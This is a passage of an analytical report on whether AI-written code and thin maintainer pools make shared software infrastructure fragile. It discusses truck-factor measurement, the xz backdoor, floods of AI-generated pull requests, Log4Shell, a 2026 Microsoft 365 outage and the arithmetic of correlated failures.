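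Finally, newer models have surpassed the tools behind all of these results. The Copilot study used a preview from 2021. Borg's participants worked in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and most of the Cursor projects had adopted it by early 2025. The agents' pull requests in the studies by Rahman and Sawada date from before August 2025, and Patel and colleagues used models such as GPT-5. The most recent data, from Xia and Miller, end in May 2026. Better models may well write simpler code and handle errors more sensibly. But they also let people produce more code with less effort, so the total maintenance burden could grow even if the code itself improves.

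### How well premise 3 holds up

The weaker form of premise 3 is reasonable but not firmly established. No study here shows that developers who inherit AI-written code reliably work faster on it. The most favourable findings are that people change it less often and that habitual AI users' code was slightly healthier. But people may change it less partly because they avoid it, and the difference in code health is too small to make up for much missing understanding. Still, the only experiment that timed human developers was too small to rule out a real advantage.

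The claim that AI-written code is harder to maintain is unproven for any given piece of code. It has more support for whole projects, where AI brings more code, more total complexity and possibly more bug fixes. For infrastructure, the volume is probably the greater concern, because people have to understand more code even if each part is as easy to read as before. Nobody has yet tested the claim on the kind of system in question, such as a large, old codebase with strict review that agents have been changing for years.

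## How few people understand the software others depend on

Somebody has to understand code well enough to repair it, even as AI adds more of it. For a good deal of infrastructure software, only one or two people do. Premise 4 is that few people understand such software already and that AI leaves even fewer who do. Researchers have studied the first claim for more than a decade. The second is harder to test because AI-written changes only began to reach open-source projects in large numbers in 2025. Nearly all the evidence concerns open-source projects, whose history anyone can read.

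### The truck factor

In 1994, someone on the Python programming language's mailing list imagined its creator, Guido van Rossum, dying suddenly. The writer had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on him. Programmers later called this risk the truck factor, after the number of people a truck would have to hit before a project was in serious trouble. It can be measured as the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave more than half of a project's files without an expert.

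Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) retell the Python story in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, which sets out a way to compute the number from a project's history. Their program lists the current source files, leaving out documentation and other people's libraries. It works out which names and email addresses belong to the same developer, then traces who created and changed each file. From this history, it gives each developer who has touched a file a score:

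3.293 + 1.098 × *created* + 0.164 × *own changes* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *others' changes*)

*Created* is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. Suppose B created a file and the history shows three changes by B and one by a colleague. B scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.492 − 0.223 = 4.66, and the colleague scores 3.293 + 0.164 − 0.445 = 3.01. An expert needs a score of at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score, so B is the file's only expert.

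Finally, the program removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, then the next, and stops once fewer than half of the files have an expert left. The number of people it has removed is the truck factor. Take a project with ten files, where A is the only expert on five, B on three, and C and D on one each:

| Step | Experts left | Files that still have an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | 10 |
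| Remove A | B, C, D | 5 |
| Remove B | C, D | 2 |

Removing A leaves exactly half of the files without an expert, so the program continues. Removing B as well leaves eight files without an expert, so the program stops and returns a truck factor of 2.

The calculation treats all files as equally important. If A's five files contain the payment logic and the rest format reports, the project is in trouble as soon as A leaves. Developers raised this problem when Avelino and colleagues asked them about the results for their own projects, and added that losing the author of a file that never changes may not matter. Developers of 49 of the 62 projects agreed at least partly that the program had named the main developers. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble, while those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought somebody else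 could take over.

### Files that their author has never read

Suppose an agent generated B's three files, and B committed them without reading them. One commit that creates a file is enough for a score of 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 = 4.56, so the program still counts B as an expert on all three and the truck factor stays at 2. But only seven files really have an expert, and only two would if A left, so the true factor is 1. A manager who trusted the computed number would think the project could lose any one developer and still have experts for half its files.

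A program that ignored the agent's account could still give the wrong number, because the commit history doesn't show who has read the code. If the agent had committed the files from its own account, this program would give 1, which is correct here. But if B had studied all three files before accepting them, the correct answer would be 2, and the program would still give 1.

*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that every measure that infers knowledge from authorship has failed at once. For most of the history of programming, code entered a project because a person wrote it, and to write it that person usually had to form what Naur called a theory of the code, at least for a while. A person can merge an agent's work without forming such a theory. Wheeler considers the obvious repairs, such as discounting lines written by agents or changes approved too quickly to have been read,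 and rejects them all because the version history no longer contains the information they would need.

Wheeler also proposes a test. In systems with a lot of AI-written code, a direct measure of what the team understands should predict how well it resolves unfamiliar incidents, and the truck factor should not. Nobody can run this test yet because no such measure exists for a whole team and a whole system. The paper contains no new data, so its central claim that authorship and understanding are no longer correlated remains a prediction.

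A truck factor based on authorship is probably biased rather than meaningless for a project that relies heavily on agents. In the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people knew code they had produced with a chatbot much better than code they had never seen, so a colleague could still have used the names on those files to find someone to ask. The link between authorship and knowledge is bound to be weaker when an agent works unattended, and it may vanish when nobody opens the result. Authorship was also an imperfect guide before AI, since people forget files they have touched only once. The bias usually makes a project look safer than it is, but nobody knows by how much.

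Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, tested how much AI-generated code could change a project's truck factor, the number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. They compared source files that linked to ChatGPT conversations with the code in those conversations, line by line, and found that an average of 39% had been copied. Then, in 24 popular projects, they randomly selected between 10% and 50% of each developer's files and removed credit for 39% of the lines the developer had added to them. Of the 120 resulting truck factors, 86 were lower than the original, typically by two developers, and one was higher. Laravel, a web framework, fell from 212 to 173 in the most severe scenario, while Facebook's React stayed at 6.

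This was a simulation that assumed developers learn less from code they copy, so it can't show that anyone understood these projects less. But a drop in the average expertise score from 2.84 to 2.72 was enough to change most of the truck factors, so a small error about who understands which code can change a project's truck factor.

### How many projects rest on one person

Despite its faults, the truck factor worked reasonably well when people wrote their own code, and most published figures come from that period. Avelino and colleagues computed it for 133 popular projects on GitHub. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,932 popular projects and found even lower factors. Other sources simply count a project's maintainers. A post by Open Source Security uses a catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects and gives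 figures for the whole catalogue and for npm, the registry JavaScript developers download packages from.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avelino and colleagues, 2016 | Truck factors of 133 popular projects | 34% have a factor of 1, 31% a factor of 2 |
| Avelino and colleagues, 2019 | Truck factors of 1,932 popular projects | 57% have a factor of 1, 25% a factor of 2 |
| Cury and Avelino | Truck factors of 24 of the most popular projects, using a different expertise formula | Median of 17 |
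| Open Source Security | Projects with a single maintainer, out of 11.8 million | About 7 million |
| Open Source Security | Packages with a single maintainer, among the 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads in a month | About half |

The median of 17 looks high partly because that sample includes very large projects such as Linux, and partly because of the formula. In 2016, Linux had a truck factor of 57, not counting the code for individual devices. Cury and Avelino's version gave it 604. The web framework Rails went from 9 to 455, though it is unlikely to have gained 446 indispensable people. What a study counts as part of the project also matters a lot. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a factor of 250 when the 2016 study included thousands of installation recipes from outsiders, and 2 when it left them out. Truck factors can show that a project is fragile,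 but they are too crude to compare projects precisely.

Counting maintainers avoids the formula, but the count can differ from the number of people who know the code. A lone maintainer may have several regular contributors who know it, and a project with five maintainers may include four who left years ago. The number of maintainers is also unknown for about 4 million projects in the catalogue. Roughly nine in ten of the rest have a single maintainer. Many of these are hobby projects that hardly anyone uses, so the figure for heavily downloaded npm packages is more informative. The pattern changes only at the very top, where nine of the ten packages with more than a billion downloads have several maintainers.

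Some of these packages are so small that a competent stranger could learn one in an afternoon, so having a single maintainer does not always mean that understanding is scarce. But a stranger who understands a fault still can't release a fix under the package's name without publishing rights. It can be hard to tell in advance whether the person who holds those rights is still active. A package may go without updates because it is finished or because its maintainer has lost interest, and users may not learn which until the first serious security report.

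The same people also look after many projects. About 900,000 people maintain npm's 4 million single-maintainer packages, so one person's departure affects more than four packages on average. The best-known example of dependence on one person is a much larger piece of software, the encryption library OpenSSL. According to the 2019 study, two thirds of all web servers used OpenSSL, and it had a single maintainer until 2014, when a serious bug called Heartbleed was found to affect millions of sites.

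### The xz backdoor

The attacker who targeted xz took advantage of its maintainer's exhaustion. xz is a set of file-compression programs that almost every version of Linux includes. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. The following year, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Over the next months, he gave Jia Tan the authority to accept changes and publish releases.

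In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and publicly reported the backdoor on 29 March, before the compromised versions reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions.

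Many people suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same scheme, but nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. Either way, the attack worked because Collin needed help and nobody else knew the project well enough to supervise the person who offered it. The attack had nothing to do with AI. Once Freund had found the cause, repair was easy because distributions could go back to an older version. The attack is evidence for the first half of premise 4 and for the danger of depending on one tired person.

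AI might make this kind of attack easier. Jia Tan spent about two years earning trust with real contributions, and an agent can produce plausible contributions quickly. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a commenter who suspects that some people are building realistic GitHub profiles to attack software that others depend on. This is one person's suspicion, but if it is right, maintainers have another reason to be wary of strangers they might one day need as successors.

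### Projects that survive the loss of their experts

Some developers in the 2016 survey said that others could take over if their main developers left, and the 2019 study measured how often that happens. Avelino and colleagues considered a core developer gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest one. By this rule, 315 of the 1,932 projects had lost all their core developers at some point, and 128 of those (41%) later recovered by gaining at least one new core developer. The new core developer arrived within a year in 64% of these recoveries. Only one arrived in 86% of them, so the typical recovered project then depended on a single new person.

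Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many smaller ones. Almost 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, usually in the first three years. Only 27% of those had recovered by finding replacements, although the paper's full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue. The projects that recovered were younger than the others when they lost their experts in the 2019 sample, but older in the larger one. This makes it hard to predict what would happen to any particular piece of infrastructure.

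People tend to take over a project because they need it. Of the 33 new core developers who answered the 2019 survey, 17 had been using the software themselves. This is encouraging for infrastructure, which has many users with a strong interest in keeping it running. Twelve respondents said that friendly, active owners or members had helped them, but five had trouble getting access to the main repository, in some cases because nobody was left to grant it.

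Neither study tested whether the successors understood the code. Both counted a project as rescued once a new person had written enough of it, a criterion with the same weakness as the original truck factor. Someone who took over an abandoned library today and had an agent rewrite most of its files would count as its new expert within a week. A recovery that takes up to a year is also much too slow for an outage, although it may be quick enough for routine upkeep.

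### More proposals for the same few reviewers

A project's maintainers have to judge the changes that others propose, and AI has made these much easier to produce. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the effect on Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other systems build on. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened twelve in under three hours. At the worst point, tests waited more than seven hours to start.

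Lamb used to review every newcomer's pull request carefully, because opening one took a lot of work and showed that the person cared about the project. That reasoning fails when someone can create a pull request by giving an agent one sentence. Some of the proposals were also hard to judge on their own. Several people had sent small fixes for the part of DataFusion that plans nested queries. Each fix made a new kind of query work but also introduced faults that produced wrong answers. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began a proper redesign. Like group A in Naur's compiler story, they knew the program well enough to see that the patches didn't fit it.

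Lamb also reports that, as volume grows, maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes just because a coding agent has. This is more worrying for premise 4 than the queue itself, because if the few people who understand a project stop reading what they merge, their understanding starts to fall behind the code.

DataFusion is one busy project, and broader surveys are mixed on how typical it is. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents from projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated. Maintainers of these larger projects named burnout as their greatest worry about AI-assisted work. But the category includes good AI-generated changes as well as bad changes, and the figures are respondents'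 impressions of their own queues.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had openly marked as "slop", their usual word for worthless AI output. They found 1,786, of which maintainers merged only 11. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026. But the pull requests came from only 76 projects, and two of those, Hugging Face's Transformers library and a Python toolkit called Click, accounted for about 42%. Half changed no more than 37 lines, and the typical rejected one was closed within about six hours.

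This suggests that a few projects bear most of the burden, though the search could find only pull requests that maintainers had labelled with certain words. It would have missed DataFusion's label "Prolific Author", for example, and any pull requests that maintainers were too tired to label.

The flood included security reports as well as code. curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security holes. In 2025 it received so many AI-generated reports that the valid share fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, as Afroz and colleagues recount. The project ended the payments in January 2026.

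### Fewer ways in for newcomers

GitHub writes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026) that pull requests are easier than ever to create, but a person still needs about as long as before to review one. In June 2026, GitHub gave projects a way to limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. DataFusion set its limit at three. Projects can exempt contributors they trust, and drafts don't count. Projects can also accept pull requests only from their own collaborators, or turn them off entirely.

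A limit of three waiting changes per person hardly affects somebody learning a project, who will rarely have more than that. It mainly stops accounts that send dozens. But closing a project to outsiders protects its present maintainers and may leave nobody to replace them, because maintainers usually begin as outsiders. They use the software, send a patch, learn from the response and eventually take on more responsibility. In the 2019 survival study, people who first contributed after the last core developers had left took part in 48% of the recoveries.

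Code review is also becoming less useful for teaching. Afroz and colleagues quote a volunteer mentor who used to enjoy reviewing beginners' mistakes because they showed real effort to learn. Now, the mentor wrote, "we are doing free work for robots to validate their code". Another mentor could once tell from a patch what had confused its author, but found that AI now hides those gaps in understanding. At the bank in the earlier example, a reviewer's question about forty thousand payments taught both him and the developer something about the network. The developer probably would not have learned anything if she had pasted his question into a chatbot and sent back its answer, though he might have.

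Data from 294 widely used projects partly support these accounts. Afroz and colleagues compared 2025 with the trend projected from the previous two years. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than expected. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged was 18% lower than expected, while the overall share fell by only about 1%. The comparison has no control group, so other changes in 2025 could be responsible. It also can't distinguish newcomers who gave up after a rejection from people who never meant to stay.

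*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) found a related pattern in projects that adopted GitHub's automated Copilot reviewer in 2025. Reviews of people's pull requests became faster, but submissions rose sharply at first. Over time, contributions from people declined while those from bots stayed high. If this continues, bots, which cannot take over a project, will do more of the work that once trained maintainers.

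But most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved. More of them thought that new contributors now need extra mentoring than thought they need less, and the mentoring falls to people who are already behind on reviews. We don't yet know whether fewer newcomers will become maintainers, since that often takes years and the surge in AI-generated submissions began little more than a year ago.

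### AI on the maintainer's side

Some maintainers welcome AI-written contributions. Miguel de Icaza has worked for seven years on SwiftTerm, a library for adding terminal windows to other programs, and estimates that AI is now involved in 80% of its pull requests. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that early AI fixes were wrong or covered up symptoms, but that within about a year most were "in the right ballpark". Users who once only complained about a bug now send a patch with their complaint. Even a patch that needs work shows that somebody had a real problem and where a solution might start.

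Before reading a patch closely, de Icaza has two AI systems review it. They regularly find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears halfway through an important fix, he can clean up the work and merge it himself. He also has AI review his own changes, because he can't remember every old assumption in a seven-year-old codebase. AI reviews that point out forgotten rules directly reduce a lone maintainer's comprehension debt.

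De Icaza's experience contradicts Lamb's less than it seems to. SwiftTerm's contributors are mostly users with a problem to solve, while many of DataFusion's newer ones probably never read what their agents sent. De Icaza also makes the final decision himself after using the AI reviews, and he knows terminal software well enough to tell a real design flaw from a false alarm. AI lets someone with that knowledge look after much more code, but it doesn't give the project a second person who could take over. SwiftTerm could flourish for years with a truck factor of 1 and then be in more trouble when its maintainer leaves, because a successor would have more code to learn.

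Maintainers who fear worthless contributions can also turn away good ones. De Icaza offered a small fix to the game engine Godot that his team had tested in production, and the maintainers refused it because he disclosed that he had used AI. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements in its own copy of the engine, which AI has made easy to maintain. De Icaza accepts that the maintainers are protecting their time, but the knowledge behind those fixes now stays within his team.

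Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code, between April and October 2025, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. By April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that worthless AI reports had stopped and that the project was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all made with AI. Good reports improve software, but each still needs someone who can judge whether the fault is real and whether the fix will break something else. A lone maintainer may find a hundred correct reports harder to handle than a hundred worthless ones, because the worthless ones can be discarded immediately.

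### How much of premise 4 survives

Most open-source projects, including many widely used ones, have only a few people who understand them. The figures depend heavily on the method, and the very largest projects are better off, but no reasonable method shows the typical library to be well staffed. There is much less evidence about private systems such as the bank's. The 1988 interviews by Curtis and colleagues suggest that big companies can also depend on one or two people, though a company can pay somebody to learn the system.

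It is plausible that AI leaves even fewer people who understand the software others depend on, but nobody has shown that fewer people now learn to maintain it. AI clearly takes up more of some maintainers' attention, and a few have begun to approve changes they don't appear to have read. But some projects are harmed more than others, and tools such as de Icaza's help maintainers recover some of the lost time. A drop in new maintainers would be hard to notice, because a project with one capable maintainer and good AI tools can run smoothly until that person leaves. By then, the usual way of counting its experts may include people who never read the code.

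## How one failure spreads through shared software

If a library's only maintainer disappears, its users have a problem. Premise 5 is that such a problem can spread to almost everyone, because a fault in one shared library or cloud reaches thousands of services.

### Inheritance, load and common causes

Failures can spread by three mechanisms, and AI-written code affects each of them differently.

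A program inherits a flaw when it runs code that contains the flaw, whether its developers chose that code or a dependency brought it in. The bank in the earlier example inherited a second set of retries from a library. The flaw spreads every time somebody installs a library that contains it, long before anything fails. Anyone with a complete list of their dependencies can trace it.

In a cascading failure, one component fails and its work shifts to others, which overload and fail in turn, even if they have no flaws of their own. When the bank's program sent a dozen messages for every stalled payment, it slowed the clearing network for all the other banks too.

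In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a flaw, even if they have no code in common and never exchange data. Before 2000, programmers working independently stored years as two digits to save memory, so thousands of unconnected programs would have misread the year 2000. A list of dependencies would not have revealed the shared flaw. People repaired most of the programs in time, largely because they knew the date decades in advance.

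### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log, a record of what they are doing. From 2013 it had a feature that treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch a value, if necessary from another computer. Programs routinely log text that strangers type, such as user names, so an attacker could type the instruction into a login form and make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. A security researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba warned the maintainers about this in November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December under the name Log4Shell, and attackers began scanning the internet for vulnerable machines almost at once.

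The volunteers who maintained Log4j published a fix within days, but it was incomplete, and they needed several more releases before the end of the month. Users had a harder job, because many of them did not know they were using Log4j. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, published that December, Wetter and Ringland of Google counted roughly 17,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main registry of Java libraries. Most of these packages used Log4j only indirectly, through other libraries, and it was often several layers down.

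A flaw deep in a chain of dependencies takes longer to patch because every layer above it may have to be updated in turn. Suppose an airline's booking program uses a reporting library, which uses a database library, which requires an old version of Log4j. The airline can wait for the database library's maintainers to switch to the new version, and then for the reporting library's maintainers to adopt that release. Either library may depend on a single tired volunteer, as xz did. Or the airline can force the newer Log4j into its program, if it knows that Log4j is there and is willing to risk breaking the database library.

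The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in July 2022 that one cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw. The board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer, though it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) similarly reports that developers keep downloading open-source software with known holes after fixes exist. The company attributes this to dependencies nobody revisits, deep layers of dependencies and the effort of upgrading. Sonatype sells tools for managing dependencies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

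Hardly anyone had to understand Log4j's code to install the new version, but people didn't know what their own systems contained. That knowledge is more basic than the understanding Naur had in mind, and an automatic inventory can provide much of it.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through servers that the company calls its networking gateway. In July 2026, Microsoft installed an update on them to fix an earlier problem. The update contained a latent defect, according to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The defect caused lock contention, in which many processes have to wait for something that only one can use at a time. Lock contention is worse on servers with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests on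 older, weaker machines and found nothing wrong. It then rolled the update out over several weeks, and the gateway ran without trouble for more than three months.

Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meetings service, then switched from another gateway to the one that Exchange uses. At the same time, nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service and the American working day reached its peak.

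| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange gateway; isolated servers begin to fail |
| 16:20 | The outage begins and engineers receive a high-priority alert |
| Before 18:20 | At the worst point, more than 80% of gateway servers are unresponsive |
| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that the overload comes from missing servers, not extra traffic |
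| 22:00 | Restarts and other attempted repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to install a fix |
| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | The impact ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |

The last times come from Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarizes the final report.

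In that final report, Microsoft (2026) maintains that the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect. Some invented numbers show how this could be true. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers, each able to handle 120 requests a second, but the defect makes a server freeze above 90. On an ordinary busy day, 7,000 requests arrive every second, or 70 per server. With 14 servers out of service, the other 86 get 81 each. Teams adds 600 requests a second, which brings each server to 88, still below 90. The American peak adds another 300, which brings each server to 92. One freezes, its share goes to the others, which then get 93 each, and more of them freeze. Once fewer than 66 servers are left, each gets over 120 requests a second, more than even a server without the defect could handle. If any one of the three conditions had been absent, the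 load on each server would have stayed below 90.

The rerouting that normally protects the service therefore spread the failure from server to server. Microsoft also had barriers that should have kept the failure within one region, but they did not work because of what the company called a separate issue.

Restarting the servers failed for a related reason. In the example, if engineers restart ten servers while 7,900 requests a second are waiting, each server gets 790 and freezes again. Going back to the previous version failed too. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a Microsoft executive explaining that the usual tools could not quickly undo a change several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour, then bring servers back in batches, starting in Asia.

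Premise 1 describes this situation, in which the standard remedies fail and somebody has to know the system. Microsoft presumably had such people, and they still took 15 hours to begin installing a fix. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes a contrasting case from October 2025, when a faulty configuration disabled much of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Engineers ended the outage after about eight hours by blocking further changes and restoring the last configuration known to work. The fault was recent, so they could undo it without writing anything new.

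Nearly all of this evidence comes from Microsoft. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, doubts that a company so large and so widely relied on can be critical enough of itself. Microsoft's two reports also differ on a detail. In the preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated problem from the day before, and in the final report it attributed it to planned maintenance.

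### The arithmetic of shared code

Sharing software does not by itself make failures more common. Suppose a thousand services each have their own component for some task, and each component has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, independently of the others. On average, ten services fail a year, and in about 96% of years the number is between four and sixteen. The chance that all thousand fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

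Suppose 1,000 systems all depend on one component that fails in 1% of years. The average is ten system failures a year, the same as if each system failed independently at that rate, but all 1,000 now fail together, about once a century on average. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 39%.

Reliability engineers often model cases between independent copies and a single shared component by assuming that some fraction of failures has a common cause. If each copy fails in 1% of years and that fraction is 10%, a common flaw disables every copy in 0.1% of years, and the other failures happen separately.

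| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Typical year | Years in which all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate components | 10 | about 10 | practically never |
| Separate components, 10% of failures from a common cause | 10 | about 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared component | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100 |

An outage at all thousand banks at once probably does more harm than outages at ten banks at a time, even though the averages are equal. When ten are down, their customers can borrow cash or pay with another card, and the banks can hire whatever experts are free. When all thousand are down, nobody has another card that works, and every bank needs the same experts.

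The example may well overstate how often shared components fail, because a popular library has more users to report its faults than a private one. If the shared component failed in only 0.1% of years, the average would drop from ten failures a year to one, and a year of total failure would be no more likely than in the middle row. Many engineers would reasonably accept that risk, but others might not if one such year could do irreversible damage.

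### Private copies of the same mistake

AI-written code could move software away from the bottom row of the table. Developers install libraries mainly because writing the same code themselves takes too long. A coding agent can write a few hundred lines for one project in minutes, and the project then doesn't have to wait for a maintainer or deal with unexpected updates. If the bank had used a small private network component instead of the library maintained by strangers, nobody would have added a second set of retries without the bank's knowledge.

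It is not clear that this shift is happening. Sonatype counted 9.8 trillion downloads from four large registries in 2025, and downloads from npm grew by 65%. But the company attributes most registry traffic to causes other than new applications or meaningful reuse. The three largest cloud providers accounted for over 86% of downloads from Maven Central, many of them by automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same packages. Developers could be replacing many small libraries with private code without visibly affecting these totals.

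A thousand private components are safer than one shared component only if their faults differ. People who write programs separately already make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities independently write a program to the same specification, then ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

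Language models probably have more in common than 27 students do. Millions of developers use a handful of models, and companies train those models on much the same public code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. These were mostly multiple-choice questions, where two wrong answers often coincide by chance, so the result does not show how often two agents would write the same bug.

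Code written by AI sometimes calls for packages that don't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked whether the packages they called for existed. Almost 20% did not, though the rates were much lower for commercial models than for open ones. The researchers then reran prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, and 43% of those names came back every time. A model can therefore give the same wrong name to many developers. If an attacker registers that name and publishes malicious code under it, developers who install the package get the attacker's code. Most of the invented names came from only one model, so variety among models offers some protection.

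Models also get version numbers wrong. Sonatype found that 27.76% of the dependency upgrades a leading model recommended were hallucinations. A version that does not exist usually does little harm because the installation fails and somebody notices, but an outdated version with a known security hole is worse because it installs and works. These errors happen because a model relying only on its training data has no information about later releases. Current agents can avoid most of them by looking the package up in the registry.

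None of these studies examined private components that agents wrote for real systems, so the common-cause fraction for AI-written code is unknown. It could be well under 10% for most faults. It is likely to be highest where the usual way of writing something is subtly wrong, because a model will tend to reproduce the usual way. For example, many published examples of retry code don't lengthen the pause between attempts. If agents separately wrote such code for a thousand banks, the banks would share no library, but when the clearing network slowed down they would all overload it with retries at the same time.

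### One fix or a thousand

Private copies also change how much work a repair takes. When a flaw turns up in a shared library, somebody who knows the library writes one fix and everybody installs it. Suppose the fix takes 40 hours to write and each of a thousand users needs two hours to install it, for a total of 2,040 hours. If each user instead has a private component with the same flaw and needs 20 hours to find, understand and correct it, the total is 20,000 hours.

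The larger difference may be in how companies learn that they have the flaw. Security researchers publish warnings about named libraries and versions, and companies use tools that scan for those names. Log4Shell took a lot of work to fix, but everyone knew what to search for. Nobody publishes a warning about a file that exists in only one bank, so even after one bank corrects its retry code, the other 999 have no particular reason to check theirs.

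Agents could greatly reduce this problem if a company can ask one to check all its code for a mistake that someone else has described. That depends on how well AI can repair systems (premise 6) and on someone describing the mistake publicly. Companies do not always publish the causes of their outages.

### A flaw in a programming language

Around 70% of the world's websites use the programming language PHP, by one common estimate. Suppose security researchers use an AI model to audit the software that runs PHP programs and find a critical flaw.

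Such a flaw could be inherited by even more software than Log4Shell was. A website could be vulnerable even if its owner had written all of its code carefully, because the flaw would be in the software that runs that code. Owners would also have little time to install a fix once it was published, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw, and AI can speed up that comparison.

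Quick patching would at least be possible, because all these sites share the same software. A small group who understood the flaw could write one fix, and everyone else would only have to install it. An AI-assisted audit of a private component, by contrast, would protect only one website.

### What would make an outage a catastrophe

An outage would be a catastrophe if it left large numbers of people without medical care, power, food or the means to pay for them for long enough to do lasting harm. This is more likely when the outage is widespread and long, people can't do the same work manually, and the tools for repairing it are down too. These conditions make one another worse. For example, a hospital can send patients elsewhere unless the outage has also hit the other hospitals, and it can keep records on paper far more easily for a day than for a month.

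Past outages have mostly met one or two of these conditions.

| Outage | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp worldwide | About 6 hours |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | 775 business customers | Up to 14 days |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Over 12 million customers in Canada | About a day |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to more than a week |
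| Azure, October 2025 | Users of Microsoft's cloud in many regions | About 8 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Millions of accounts worldwide | Almost 24 hours |

The broad outages ended within about a day, and the one that lasted two weeks affected only 775 companies. The CrowdStrike outage came closest to being both broad and long. The security company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers could no longer start properly, and people had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. The cause was soon known, but the repairs were slow because there were so many computers to fix.

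Past outages have also disabled repair tools. Facebook's engineers lost their usual internal tools because those ran on the network that had gone down. Engineers at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, had the same trouble because they reached their equipment through the network they were trying to fix, and many of their phones depended on it. In the Microsoft 365 outage, administrators at customer companies lost access to Intune, which they use to manage their staff's devices, according to a press report quoted in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026).

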